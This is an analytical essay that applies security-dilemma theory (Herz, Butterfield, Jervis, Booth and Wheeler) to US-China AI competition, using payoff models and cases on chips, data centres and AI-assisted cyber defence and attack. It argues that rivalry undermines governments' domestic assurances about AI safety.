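# The security dilemma in great-power AI competition and the limits of reassurance at home

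## The argument and the background it needs

In international relations, a security dilemma arises when steps that a state takes for its own safety make other states feel less safe, so that they respond and all may end up worse off. Many scholars now apply the idea to artificial intelligence (AI), where the United States and China are investing heavily and watching each other's investment closely. Both governments, and the European Union, also assure their own citizens that the dangers of AI are manageable. A government that feels it must keep up with a rival may find it harder to keep its promises at home, or to get anyone to believe them.

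That worry can be stated as an argument with five premises. To follow it, readers need some background on how states deal with one another, what AI is worth to them, and who is ahead.

### Promises between states

Inside a country, someone who breaks a contract can be taken to court, and the police can enforce the court's decision. States have no such court or police above them. International-relations scholars call this absence of a higher authority anarchy, a term that does not imply disorder here. The United Nations does not serve as a higher authority over great powers, since the United States and China each hold a veto in its Security Council.

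The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), started from this missing "international sovereign". Its absence permits wars and also makes it harder for states that are satisfied with the status quo to reach goals they share. Suppose Washington and Beijing would both prefer to develop AI more slowly, provided the other did too. Neither could sue the other for cheating, so a promise to hold back would be worth only as much as each side's ability to check on the other and its readiness to respond to a breach.

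States can cooperate even under anarchy. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) pointed out that governments often bind themselves to mutually beneficial arrangements through tacit bargains, formal negotiation and international regimes (standing sets of rules and institutions). He sought to explain why cooperation emerges in some cases and not in others. Constructivist scholars go further, arguing that anarchy does not breed suspicion by itself and that states learn to see each other as enemies or partners from how they behave towards each other over time. So the lack of an enforcer makes promises about AI fragile, but it does not determine whether two particular states will keep them.

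### What AI is worth to a state

AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a new type of missile. It is already economically important. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), a summary of Stanford University's annual AI Index, reported total AI investment of $581.7 billion, including $285.9 billion of private investment in the United States, and productivity gains of 14% to 50%.

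The military uses are just as broad. *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* (Meserole, 2018) describes armed forces building AI into tanks, artillery, aircraft and submarines, and into command centres and supply systems. The advantages planners hope for include fighting at a speed no human staff could match, as well as more routine gains such as better logistics and training.

The direction in which AI spreads ties wealth to military power. Many earlier technologies began in military laboratories and spread to civilian life. Schmid, Pham and Ferl (2024) note in *Trust in artificial intelligence* that private companies do most AI development and the results then spread to the armed forces. The link between civilian and military AI varies from place to place. The Pentagon commissions specific projects from technology companies, while China's official policy of "military–civil fusion"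 binds its civilian AI sector more closely to its army. The EU keeps the two further apart, and its AI Act of 2024 does not cover systems built exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. But everywhere the same chips, data centres and engineers can serve civilian and military purposes, which makes AI a dual-use technology. Volz and Metz (2026) wrote in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*, a New York Times report on the eve of a US-China summit in September, that both countries regard the race as decisive for military, technological and economic advantage.

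### Who leads in late 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for most of the competition over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese developers with competitive models, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Even the food-delivery company Meituan has one, which it trained entirely on Chinese chips. American laboratories mostly keep their best models proprietary, while Chinese companies are strong in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The two countries are also partly pursuing different goals. According to *Two Loops* (2026), a report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), the leading American laboratories are betting that superior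 hardware will yield transformative capabilities. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work.

The American advantage is clearest in chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei, the company central to China's effort to replace American chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity in 2026 as its American rival Nvidia. Smuggled chips may have made up roughly a third of China's total by the end of 2025. Neither country is self-sufficient, though. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*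 records that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. China has the advantage in energy, which TIME reported could become critical if its chip shortage eases. Europe is far behind on hardware, and the EU's influence comes from writing rules. In May 2025, Epoch AI found that Germany and France played only marginal roles in large AI computing clusters.

How far ahead the United States is depends on what one measures. Volz and Metz give about six months as the general estimate among Western experts. Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the start of 2026, with a range of four to 14. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a Chinese model released in June 2026 and judged it about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from the previous December,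 which also suggests a lag of about six months. The AI Index, as Caixin reports it, puts the performance gap between the top models at 2.7%, and a small difference in scores is compatible with a lag of half a year. More recent judgements diverge. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, concluded in November that the assumed six-month lead no longer exists in cybersecurity. A week later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models could slip to as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The China scholar Samm Sacks, quoted in the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), calls the gap "narrow and fragile". Most of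 this evidence fits a lead of around half a year that is smaller in some fields and possibly growing overall.

### Three things that "security" can mean

Physical security, or security-as-survival, is safety from death, injury and destruction. Ontological security, which Schmid and colleagues call security-as-being, is a stable sense of who one is and how the world works. Domestic reassurance is a government's effort to persuade its own people that a danger is under control and that its policies are worth the risks.

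Physical security and reassurance do not always go together. A government that makes a company fix a dangerous flaw in a model and tells nobody has improved physical security but reassured no one. A minister's calm speech about "trustworthy AI" may make listeners feel that the world is still in familiar hands, whether or not anyone has fixed anything.

### The argument in five premises

1. A state cannot be sure what a rival's investment in AI is for.
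2. It therefore answers that investment with investment of its own.
3. The exchange leaves both states physically less secure than mutual restraint would.
4. Governments nevertheless tell their people that the risks of AI can be solved.
5. Keeping that promise needs time, caution and openness, and rivalry reduces all three.

Conclusion: competition between great powers in AI undermines domestic reassurance.

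The spread of Chinese open-weight models illustrates the uncertainty described in premise 1. Gul describes a crowd of companies that compete as fiercely with one another as with foreigners. The House Homeland Security Committee sees many of the same companies as part of a deliberate state strategy. It cites an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", along with state funds and subsidised computing that help developers sustain heavy losses. A cheap, freely available model is consistent with either account, so an American official deciding how to respond cannot tell which is right by inspecting the model. The committee's first set of recommendations, headed "Build the American Alternative", is the sort of response that premise 2 describes.

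Premise 3 is that both states are less safe than they would be if both held back. Mutual restraint may not be achievable, given how hard it is to enforce promises between states. The premise does not imply that both are less safe than they were ten years ago, or that either would be safer if it alone held back. A state that stopped while its rival carried on might well be in more danger, which is why stopping alone looks so unattractive. The abstract of *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* describes the underlying problem similarly: policies that increase one state's security tend to decrease that of others, which makes it hard for states to realise their common interests.

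Premise 4 is about what governments tell their citizens, whereas the earlier premises are about relations between states. Schmid and colleagues studied 31 American, Chinese and EU policy documents from 2015 to 2023 and found that all three governments present the risks of AI as manageable. The word "solved" in the premise needs care, because a problem can be solvable in principle and still go unsolved if nobody makes the effort. Citizens presumably hear the stronger promise that someone will deal with the risks, and the rest of the argument concerns that promise.

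Under premise 5, dealing with the risks requires time, caution and openness. Developers and regulators need time to find out what a new model can do before millions of people depend on it. Caution means being prepared to delay or abandon a model that fails its tests, even one that has cost a great deal to build. Openness lets outside experts check the work and lets the public learn of failures. A rival close behind increases the disadvantages of all three. A month of testing shortens the lead by a month, the rival may build a model that the leader cancelled, and the rival can read whatever an outside inspector publishes for citizens.

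The argument depends on some of its five premises more than others. The conclusion could hold without premise 3. Even if rival investments in AI deterred war and left both countries safer from attack, premises 4 and 5 would still apply, and haste and secrecy could still stop either government from making its own AI systems safe. If premise 3 is true, it adds a separate problem, because a government might make every system within its borders reliable and still leave its people exposed to a more dangerous rival. Premise 5 is indispensable. If rivalry did not reduce time, caution or openness, or if it pushed governments to take safety more seriously, the promise at home could still be a good one even if the competition were as intense as anyone fears.

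### Two readings of "undermine"

The conclusion can mean that competition makes the assurance less true, because the risks are less under control than they would have been without the rivalry, whatever people think. It can also mean that competition leads fewer people to believe the assurance, or makes them believe it less firmly, whether or not it is true.

Suppose a government tells its people that no company may release a frontier model until outside testers have had it for three months. Then a laboratory in a rival country releases something startling. Officials might quietly let the testing period shrink to two weeks, making the assurance false without reducing public trust in it, because nobody outside the ministry would know. Or they might keep the full three months, but citizens who read about a race every day might decide that somebody must be cutting corners, so fewer people would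 believe the assurance even though it was still true.

The two readings therefore call for different evidence. Testing periods, cancelled releases, accidents and concealed failures help show whether the assurance is true. Opinion polls measure whether people believe it, but they can't establish that widespread distrust is deserved. The readings also describe different harms. If an assurance becomes less true but is still widely believed, the public has little reason to demand better, and the danger can grow without much political resistance. If people stop believing a true assurance, a government may struggle to win support for policies that work.

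Both readings are causal claims, so showing that rivalry undermines reassurance means showing that the assurance would have been truer, or more widely believed, if the rivalry had been weaker. If an assurance was unfounded from the start because nobody knew how to make the technology safe, competition did not make it less true. Nor did rivalry between China and the United States cause the distrust of citizens who fear for their jobs or who distrust everything their government tells them.

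## What a security dilemma is

The argument's first three premises amount to a claim that AI competition is a security dilemma. The concept is narrower than everyday use suggests. Two rivals can distrust each other, arm against each other and even go to war without being in a security dilemma. The distinction matters because a policy that helps in one kind of conflict can be disastrous in another.

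### How the idea developed

The political scientist John Herz coined the term early in the Cold War. *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950) begins with groups that live under anarchy. Each group worries that the others will attack, dominate or annihilate it, so it acquires more power. That makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst. Since no group ever feels entirely safe, the "vicious circle of security and power accumulation" continues. The circle can begin even if no group wants to conquer another. Herz thought that human societies had faced this problem throughout history and that the nuclear standoff was only its extreme form.

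The British historian Herbert Butterfield reached a similar idea by thinking about how historians explain wars. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950), he observed that people in the middle of a war see only the enemy's sins, while historians writing long afterwards often find that each side was partly in the right and that both were in a "terrible predicament". He developed the point in *History and Human Relations* (1951). According to Booth and Wheeler's *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (2008), Butterfield blamed an inability to enter into other people's fear. A government knows that its own intentions are peaceful and fails to see how threatening it looks to a neighbour that cannot know them.

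Herz and Butterfield disagreed about how much the security dilemma explains. Butterfield saw it at the root of all wars, while Herz made an exception for Nazi Germany, whose aggression might have come from ambition rather than fear. They also disagreed about whether understanding the dilemma would help. *To put oneself into the other fellow's place* (Wheeler, 2008) describes Herz's belief that the superpowers had to know about the dilemma to moderate their competition. Herz later lost confidence that the United States could act on that knowledge.

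Jervis built on both Butterfield and Herz. He became so closely associated with the concept that one American scholar admitted at a conference to having thought he invented it, a story Booth and Wheeler tell in H-Diplo's *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis* (2022). His book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) sets out two models of conflict. In the spiral model, which develops Butterfield's argument, states mistake each other's defensive measures for aggression and respond in ways that confirm the mistake. In the deterrence model, which develops Herz's exception, one state really is an aggressor and concessions only encourage it.

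Two years later Jervis explained why the spiral is so much more common between states than between neighbours. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars. Britain before the First World War needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. Germany had colonies and trade to lose, so the British navy threatened it whatever the British intended. The British saw the new German fleet as a weapon aimed at them, correctly in Jervis's view, but overlooked how threatening their own fleet looked to Germany.

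The spiral gets worse when leaders do not know that it exists. When the US Senate considered the North Atlantic Treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that only a country contemplating aggression had cause to fear it. On that reasoning, any Soviet objection to the treaty would prove hostile intent. Jervis used the exchange to show how a government that thinks its own peaceful intentions are obvious will mistake another country's fear for hostility.

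Booth and Wheeler divide the security dilemma into two decisions. In the dilemma of interpretation, leaders must judge whether a rival is arming to protect itself or to change the status quo. In the dilemma of response, they must then choose whether to deter the rival or reassure it. Leaders who wrongly suspect a rival can create hostility that neither side wanted, and those who wrongly trust it can expose their country to coercion. Booth and Wheeler use the term "security paradox" only when states that seek just their own safety provoke each other and all end up less secure. They complain that many writers confuse this outcome with the dilemma that produced it, although leaders can also handle a security dilemma well.

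### Jervis's four cases

In the 1978 article, Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends mainly on the offence-defence balance and on distinguishability.

The offence-defence balance describes whether attacking or defending is easier and cheaper with the available technology. It depends partly on how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. Suppose a rival adds $100 million. If 50 cents of defence offsets a dollar of offence, the state can restore its security for $50 million, the rival can answer with $25 million, and each further reply is smaller. If it takes $1.50, the replies grow to $150 million and then $225 million. The balance also depends on how much striking first helps. If it gives a large advantage, waiting in a crisis is dangerous for both sides, and a war can start that both would have preferred to avoid.

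Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell defensive or civilian capabilities from offensive or military ones. Fortifications cannot move into a neighbour's territory, so a state that relies on them poses little threat to others. Tanks can lead an invasion or help stop one. At the disarmament conferences between the world wars, the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on which end of it one is looking at. John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that there were clear cases on either side even if nobody could draw a fine line between them. Jervis largely agreed with Simon. Most weapons have both uses, but some are much more useful for attacking, and most delegations accepted that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were among them. Charles Glaser, a political scientist who has refined the theory, suggests comparing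 how easy defence would be if both sides had a weapon with how easy it would be if neither did. Dual-use technology makes these judgements harder.

Combining the two variables gives four cases.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | The dilemma is most severe. Peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and have reason to strike first. | The dilemma is real but milder. One state's build-up protects it more than it endangers others. |
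| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | There may be no dilemma, but aggression is possible. States get some warning of an attack. | There is no dilemma and little danger. Peaceful states can defend themselves without alarming anyone. |

Jervis thought most periods of history come closest to the case where defence has the advantage but defensive forces can't be told apart from offensive ones. Fortifications and natural obstacles usually favour the defender, but states add armies and mobile guns that could also support an attack. Peaceful states can still live together in this case if they are roughly equal in strength and do not demand too much security. Their leaders can react slowly, and a state that spends less than its rival gives some evidence that it is not planning a conquest.

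Missile submarines show how states could reach the bottom right-hand case. A submarine can retaliate against cities after a nuclear attack, but its missiles are of little use against the other side's submarines. Each superpower could therefore build as many as it liked without making the other's submarines less safe. This holds only if anti-submarine weapons remain ineffective and neither side believes it could fight a limited nuclear war. If anti-submarine weapons became effective, the same forces would belong in the bottom left-hand case. A state could then show restraint by not hunting its rival's submarines, but it would still have to watch for signs that the rival was hunting its own.

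Europe before 1914 comes closest to the worst case because its leaders misjudged their weapons. Trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage, as the war soon proved. But Bismarck's quick victories over Austria and France had persuaded generals that the attacker would win, so governments recruited allies early, reacted sharply to one another's military budgets and felt they had to move first in a crisis. Jervis argued that Europe would have been in the safest of the four cases if its leaders had understood these weapons. Leaders' beliefs about a new technology can therefore cause a severe dilemma even when the technology itself would not.

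### How much trust restraint requires

Jervis also used simple games to show when cooperation is likely. Suppose two states must each choose whether to race ahead with a new technology or hold back. The numbers below are the value of each outcome to one state, and the other state values its own outcomes in the same way.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 4 | 0 |
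| **State races** | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is the best outcome for both states. But a state that holds back while its rival races gets nothing, so each has to estimate the chance, *p*, that the other will hold back. On average, holding back yields 4*p* and racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is worthwhile only if 4*p* is at least 2 + *p*, so *p* must be at least 2/3. A state that puts the chance at 60% does better by racing, even though it would prefer that neither state raced.

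The threshold is *L*/(*L* + *G*), where *L* is what a state loses by holding back when its rival races (here 2 − 0 = 2) and *G* is what it gains by matching a rival's restraint instead of exploiting it (here 4 − 3 = 1).

If holding back alone is much more dangerous, with a payoff of −4, the loss rises from 2 to 6 and the threshold rises to 6/7, or about 86%. Each state then needs much more confidence in the other, even though neither has become more aggressive and both still like mutual restraint best. The threshold falls if mutual racing becomes less attractive. If its payoff were 1 instead of 2, with the other original payoffs unchanged, a 50% chance of restraint by the rival would be enough. This is why Jervis thought that states are more likely to cooperate when an arms race would be very harmful and they could survive being cheated.

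If racing alone instead has a payoff of 5 and the other original payoffs stay the same, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 5 rather than 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. The inequality would require *p* to be at least 2, which is impossible for a probability, so even a state certain that its rival will hold back has no reason to hold back itself.

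Game theorists call the first situation a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, though any of them might run off after a rabbit. Trust can solve the problem. If each state is confident enough that the other will hold back, both do, and neither has a reason to change its mind. But mutual racing is just as stable, and suspicion can grow because a hunter who openly questions whether the others are reliable gives them a reason to doubt that hunter.

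With the payoff of 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust cannot solve it when the states play only once. Repetition can help if each state threatens to race forever once the other races. Cheating then brings 5 once and 2 in every later round, while mutual restraint brings 4 every time. Restraint is the better choice as long as each state values the next round at least a third as much as the current one. The threat of retaliation sustains this bargain, so each side must be able to detect cheating.

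Jervis also described Chicken, a game in which mutual racing is the worst outcome. If racing alone is worth 5 and mutual racing is worth −1, a state should hold back when it thinks there is less than a 50% chance that its rival will hold back. Each side then has a reason to look reckless, in the hope that the other will back down, so wanting to avoid the same disaster is not enough to make them cooperate.

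Real governments rarely know which game their rival is playing. The political scientist Andrew Kydd treats trust as a belief about whether the other side would return cooperation or exploit it. Suppose a state in the original stag hunt thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival values racing alone at 5. Such a rival will race whatever happens, so the chance of restraint is at most 60%. That is below the threshold of 2/3, so the state races. If the rival wanted mutual restraint, it now has evidence that its hope was mistaken. This is the pure form of a security dilemma, in which two states that want the same outcome fail to reach it because they doubt each other.

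### What it is not

H-Diplo credits Glaser with the terms "security-seeking" and "greedy", which now mark the main boundary of the concept. A security-seeking state wants only to keep what it has, while a greedy state wants more even when it is safe. In the example, a security-seeking state values racing alone at 3 and a greedy state values it at 5. Randall Schweller, another political scientist, pointed out in 1996 that a world of states known to be greedy would be insecure but would contain no dilemma. States known to be security-seeking would be safe, so the dilemma arises only when security-seeking states cannot recognise each other.

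Scholars disagree about how strictly to apply the term. Shiping Tang, who compared the versions of Herz, Butterfield and Jervis, counts a case as a security dilemma only if there is anarchy, neither side has malign intentions, and the states have accumulated some power, including some ability to attack. Booth and Wheeler start from decision-makers' uncertainty, so leaders may face a dilemma of interpretation even if the rival later turns out to be greedy. In their account, the dilemma ends when leaders conclude that the rival is a definite threat, and they then face a "strategic challenge". This version describes what a government experiences at the time, but Tang's is the better test of whether a conflict was a tragedy that reassurance might have prevented, which is the kind of claim premise 3 makes.

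An arms race is an abnormally fast military build-up in which rivals respond to each other. It describes what states do, whereas a security dilemma is one possible reason for doing it. Two greedy states can have an arms race without misunderstanding each other. Security-seeking states can face a dilemma without racing, particularly when defence is cheap and each reply is smaller than the last. Military spending can also rise for domestic reasons. Jervis mentioned pressure from a military-industrial complex, which may value arms for their own sake. Budgets that rise together are therefore not evidence that either government is responding to the other, let alone that fear is the cause.

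Deterrence fails against an aggressor when the defender looks too weak or too unwilling to fight, whereas a spiral occurs when the defender looks too threatening. More weapons may stop an aggressor but will alarm a frightened state, and concessions may calm a frightened state but will tempt an aggressor. British leaders in the 1930s had learned from the First World War that harsh reactions could cause needless conflict. They assumed that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, and their attempt at conciliation, in Jervis's judgement, "helped destroy Europe". Knowing about the security dilemma can make people more likely to mistake an aggressor for a frightened state.

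Many real states are neither purely security-seeking nor purely greedy. Some believe they can be safe only if they expand, or only if their rival is insecure. France's revolutionary government in 1799 wanted to protect the republic and the territory it already held, but it thought only an offensive could do so, and its neighbours had to fight it whatever its motive. A state may also be security-seeking on one issue and greedy on another. In the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to avoid nuclear war and sometimes agreed to limit their arsenals, but each also saw the other's political system as a threat and tried to undermine it. Jervis called this a "deep security dilemma", though Booth and Wheeler doubt that it was a security dilemma. Better signals might have eased the fear of a surprise attack, but they could not have made the two ideologies compatible. It is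 therefore more useful to ask what a great power wants from a particular competition than whether it is greedy in general.

### Can states escape it?

Realist scholars, who explain international politics mainly through power and anarchy, disagree about whether security-seeking states can ever escape the dilemma.

John Mearsheimer, the best-known offensive realist, argues that no state can be sure of another's intentions, and that even sincere assurances may not outlast the leaders who give them. A mistake could destroy a state. Booth and Wheeler quote Barry Posen's statement of the underlying rule, that states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible". Mearsheimer concludes that the safest course is to become as powerful as possible, ideally more powerful than any other state, so the international system pushes even states that want only security to act aggressively.

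Defensive realists accept that intentions are uncertain but deny that this settles what states should do. Assuming the worst can cause needless arms races and wars. The payoff example shows that a state does not need certainty, because a two-thirds chance is enough in the original version. The required level of confidence also varies. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could be relaxed about trouble on the Continent because the sea gave it time to respond after an aggressor had revealed its intentions. Austria faced the same anarchy but could not wait, because it had strong powers on several sides. Glaser made the general point in 1997 that cooperation can be much more attractive in some cases than in others, even though anarchy is constant.

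Defensive realists add that states can ease the dilemma. They can permit inspections, which give warning of cheating, or break one large bargain into many small ones so that no single betrayal is ruinous. They can also choose weapons that are better for defending than attacking, one of the costly signals that might show a state's intentions. Under the Washington naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of America's and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, which was meant to make it harder for either to attack the other. This eased the dilemma for a time, but the agreements did not survive Japan's later expansion.

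Offensive realists reply that leaders cannot safely make the distinctions between attack and defence that such measures rely on, and that a rival that is peaceful today may be aggressive in 20 years. The second point is hard to answer, since no inspection can reveal the intentions of a future government, but it does not show that escaping the dilemma is impossible. Booth and Wheeler point to Western Europe, where countries that fought each other for centuries no longer target one another's forces and war between them has become practically unthinkable. By 2002 Jervis too had come to think the United States, the EU, Japan and a few other democracies had escaped the prospect of war among themselves without a central authority. That group did not include China or Russia, so these examples show that escape is possible, but not that the most distrustful pairs of states can manage it.

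This dispute depends more on how bad it would be to trust the wrong rival than on whether intentions are knowable. If holding back alone had a value of −100 in the original example, the threshold would be 102/103, or about 99%, and offensive and defensive realists would give almost the same advice. If a state could fall behind for a while and recover, it could reasonably take a chance on a rival it only half trusted.

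### A checklist

A real competition is a security dilemma in the strict sense only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. No higher authority can enforce promises between the states.
2. Each state mainly wants to keep what it has, at least in the competition in question, and would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone.
3. Neither can be confident that this is true of the other, now or in the future.
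4. Steps that one state takes for its own safety make the other less safe, or its leaders believe that they do.
5. The other state responds because of that fear, and would have done less without it.

It takes separate evidence to establish whether the responses leave both states less secure than they would have been under mutual restraint.

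## Why AI makes intentions hard to read

Jervis asked whether outsiders can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. With AI, they often have to work out first whether they are looking at a weapon at all. A new Chinese data centre might train a chatbot, help design a missile, or both. This added uncertainty is the main reason to believe premise 1, that a state cannot be sure what a rival's investment in AI is for.

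Meserole pointed out in 2018 that new military technology also leaves planners unsure how a rival will use it and how powerful it will become. In the 1930s every major power knew roughly what radar, aircraft and mechanised artillery could do, but nobody knew how they would work in battle until Germany overran Poland and France. Early in the Cold War, Washington and Moscow each feared that the other would develop more powerful nuclear missiles. AI raises both worries. Its military uses are too varied for rivals to foresee the combinations, and its progress is fairly predictable in the short run but not in the long run. Even a state that knew everything about a rival's present systems might therefore not know what to prepare for.

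### How a civilian technology becomes a threat

Lupovici (2021), in *The dual-use security dilemma and the social construction of insecurity*, combined the security dilemma's spiral of fear and response with securitisation theory. To securitise an issue is to present it as a threat so grave that it justifies exceptional measures. Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009), in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, had already applied the theory to computer networks. They argued that network security matters politically because people connect it to something larger, such as the state, the nation or the economy.

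In Lupovici's account, the spiral starts when one state holds a technology with civilian and military uses. Speakers in another state, whom he calls "enunciators", describe the technology as a source of danger and so win support for measures against its owner. The owner's response makes the other state feel less secure, which strengthens the speakers' case.

Public argument matters more in AI competition than in a classic arms race, because someone has to make the case that a chatbot or a telephone exchange is as threatening as a missile obviously is. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford master's thesis, describes the trade-off for governments. Calling a rival's civilian technology a threat can rally support at home, but the rival may do the same in return and leave both less secure. Huawei, which makes telecommunications equipment as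 well as chips, is an example. In 2012 a US House of Representatives committee questioned one of its executives and reported that the company had not given clear or complete answers about its links to the Chinese government and army. American officials and foreign governments cited that report for years. The committee complained largely about what it could not find out, and that uncertainty became a reason for restrictions.

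Securitisation theory explains how a belief in danger spreads but does not address whether the belief is right. Kot criticises the theory for giving policymakers little help in deciding when to treat a technology as a threat.

### Kot's test

Kot's "dual-use distinguishability" concerns only the line between civilian and military uses. He argues that it depends on the country that owns a technology as well as on the technology itself, which earlier writers had mostly focused on. As evidence, he notes that Washington worries much less about Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips than about China's rise. Two features of a country matter in his account. Civil–military integration is the extent to which civilian and military industries share technology, staff and factories, and state–business relations concern how far private companies must serve the state's aims. Where the sectors are closely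 integrated and companies answer to the state, foreigners will see any civilian advance as a possible military one.

He hypothesizes that US export controls tighten when Americans see China's civilian and military sectors as more integrated, and when they see Chinese business as more subordinate to the state. He tests both hypotheses by process tracing, which means following a single case through time and looking for evidence that the supposed cause produced the effect. The case is US export controls on China from the Korean War to 2025, and he uses their strictness to measure how threatened Washington felt.

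In the 1990s, as private business grew in China, American officials thought they could allow sales to civilians while refusing the army. A 1996 rule let Chinese civilian buyers import computers up to 3.5 times as powerful as those military buyers could get without a licence. That confidence faded under Xi Jinping, who made military–civil fusion a national strategy. The US Entity List names foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American technology. Between May 2019 and March 2025, the number of Chinese organisations on it for supporting military uses rose from 132 to 712. In October 2022 Washington went beyond listing individual buyers and restricted advanced chips for all of China. Kot concludes that the evidence supports both hypotheses.

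The sequence fits Kot's theory, but it also fits a simpler one in which growing hostility caused both the controls and the belief that Chinese companies work for the army. In the 1980s, when both countries feared the Soviet Union, the United States sold China some military equipment and cared little where its civilian technology ended up. Distinguishability seems to matter only between states that already distrust each other. Kot acknowledges the problem. A proper test would compare two periods with equal hostility but different distinguishability, and he doubts that such a pair exists. His measures also overlap, since he treats the growing Entity List both as a sign of how Americans saw Chinese companies and as part of their response.

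The thesis also doesn't examine how Beijing sees the United States, but it cites research that finds American public and private institutions even more closely intertwined in defence innovation than China's. If Kot is right, Chinese officials should find American AI companies at least as hard to read.

### Four hard examples

A large data centre is difficult to hide. Satellites can photograph the buildings and cooling plant, and the electricity supply gives a rough idea of capacity, but neither shows what the computers are running. Hickey (2024), an analyst at OpenAI, notes in *The GPT Dilemma* that computing power meant for climate models can also run simulations for military planning. The owner can switch between them without changing the building. A data centre favours neither attack nor defence, because it helps with whatever its owner chooses to run. A nervous rival therefore has to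 guess how the owner will use it, even though the owner may not have decided yet.

Outsiders can learn who made an advanced chip, how fast it is and often who bought it first, but finding the final user is much harder. If the US government blacklists one buyer, a new company can place the next order. American officials justified the 2022 export controls partly by citing the Chinese army's use of supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, but the controls also covered ordinary commercial chips.

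The intent behind the chip controls was hard to read from the Chinese side too. US officials said the controls targeted China's armed forces, not its economy. One analyst quoted by Kot thought they openly blocked China's path to becoming "an advanced economic peer". Scholars disagree about whether such controls are defensive, because they keep critical technology from a rival, or offensive, because they hold back its industry. Chips, like data centres, strengthen both attack and defence.

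A frontier model that finds software flaws is the hardest of the four to interpret, because a defender who wants to repair flaws and an attacker who wants to exploit them both start by looking for them. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders need offensive AI agents to predict how AI attackers will behave. A state with purely defensive aims would therefore have a good reason to build a hacking agent. Its rival can see the flaws that the state's companies publish and repair, but not any that its intelligence services keep for later use.

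The best recent evidence on defence comes from Project Glasswing. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's rules already barred companies controlled from China or Russia. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared these firms with Chinese technology firms that had no access. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. The data do not show whether customers installed the repairs, so they are better evidence about software makers than about the security of software in use.

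AI has also helped attackers. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reported in November that Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant had found AI-powered attacks running at machine speed, including one system that exploited flaws without human input. Two weeks earlier, *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) described similar findings by the security companies CrowdStrike and Kaspersky about hackers linked to China. Patches already existed for the flaws in the case Google found, so the attacks could succeed only against organisations that had not installed them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026), likewise found no new weaknesses or unusual tools in recent incidents, but the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent.

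Time to install repairs is therefore very valuable, and AI is reducing it. In October 2026 researchers used an OpenAI model to find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. According to *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they planned to distribute the repair before announcing the problem, but the secret came out more than six hours early. One software supplier had heard from a researcher that something was wrong with PHP and independently found the flaw that night. An attacker with a similar model and hint could presumably have done the same.

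Some general arguments about the offence-defence balance favour attackers and others favour defenders. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) observes that an attacker needs only one critical flaw, while a defender has to repair them all. But an attack usually takes several steps, and each gives the defender a chance to notice. In a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 61%. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests in which AI agents attacked rival systems and defended their own. When defenders also had to keep their services running, their success rate did not differ significantly from the attackers' rate of breaking in. This is evidence against an automatic advantage for attackers, though real networks are much messier than contests.

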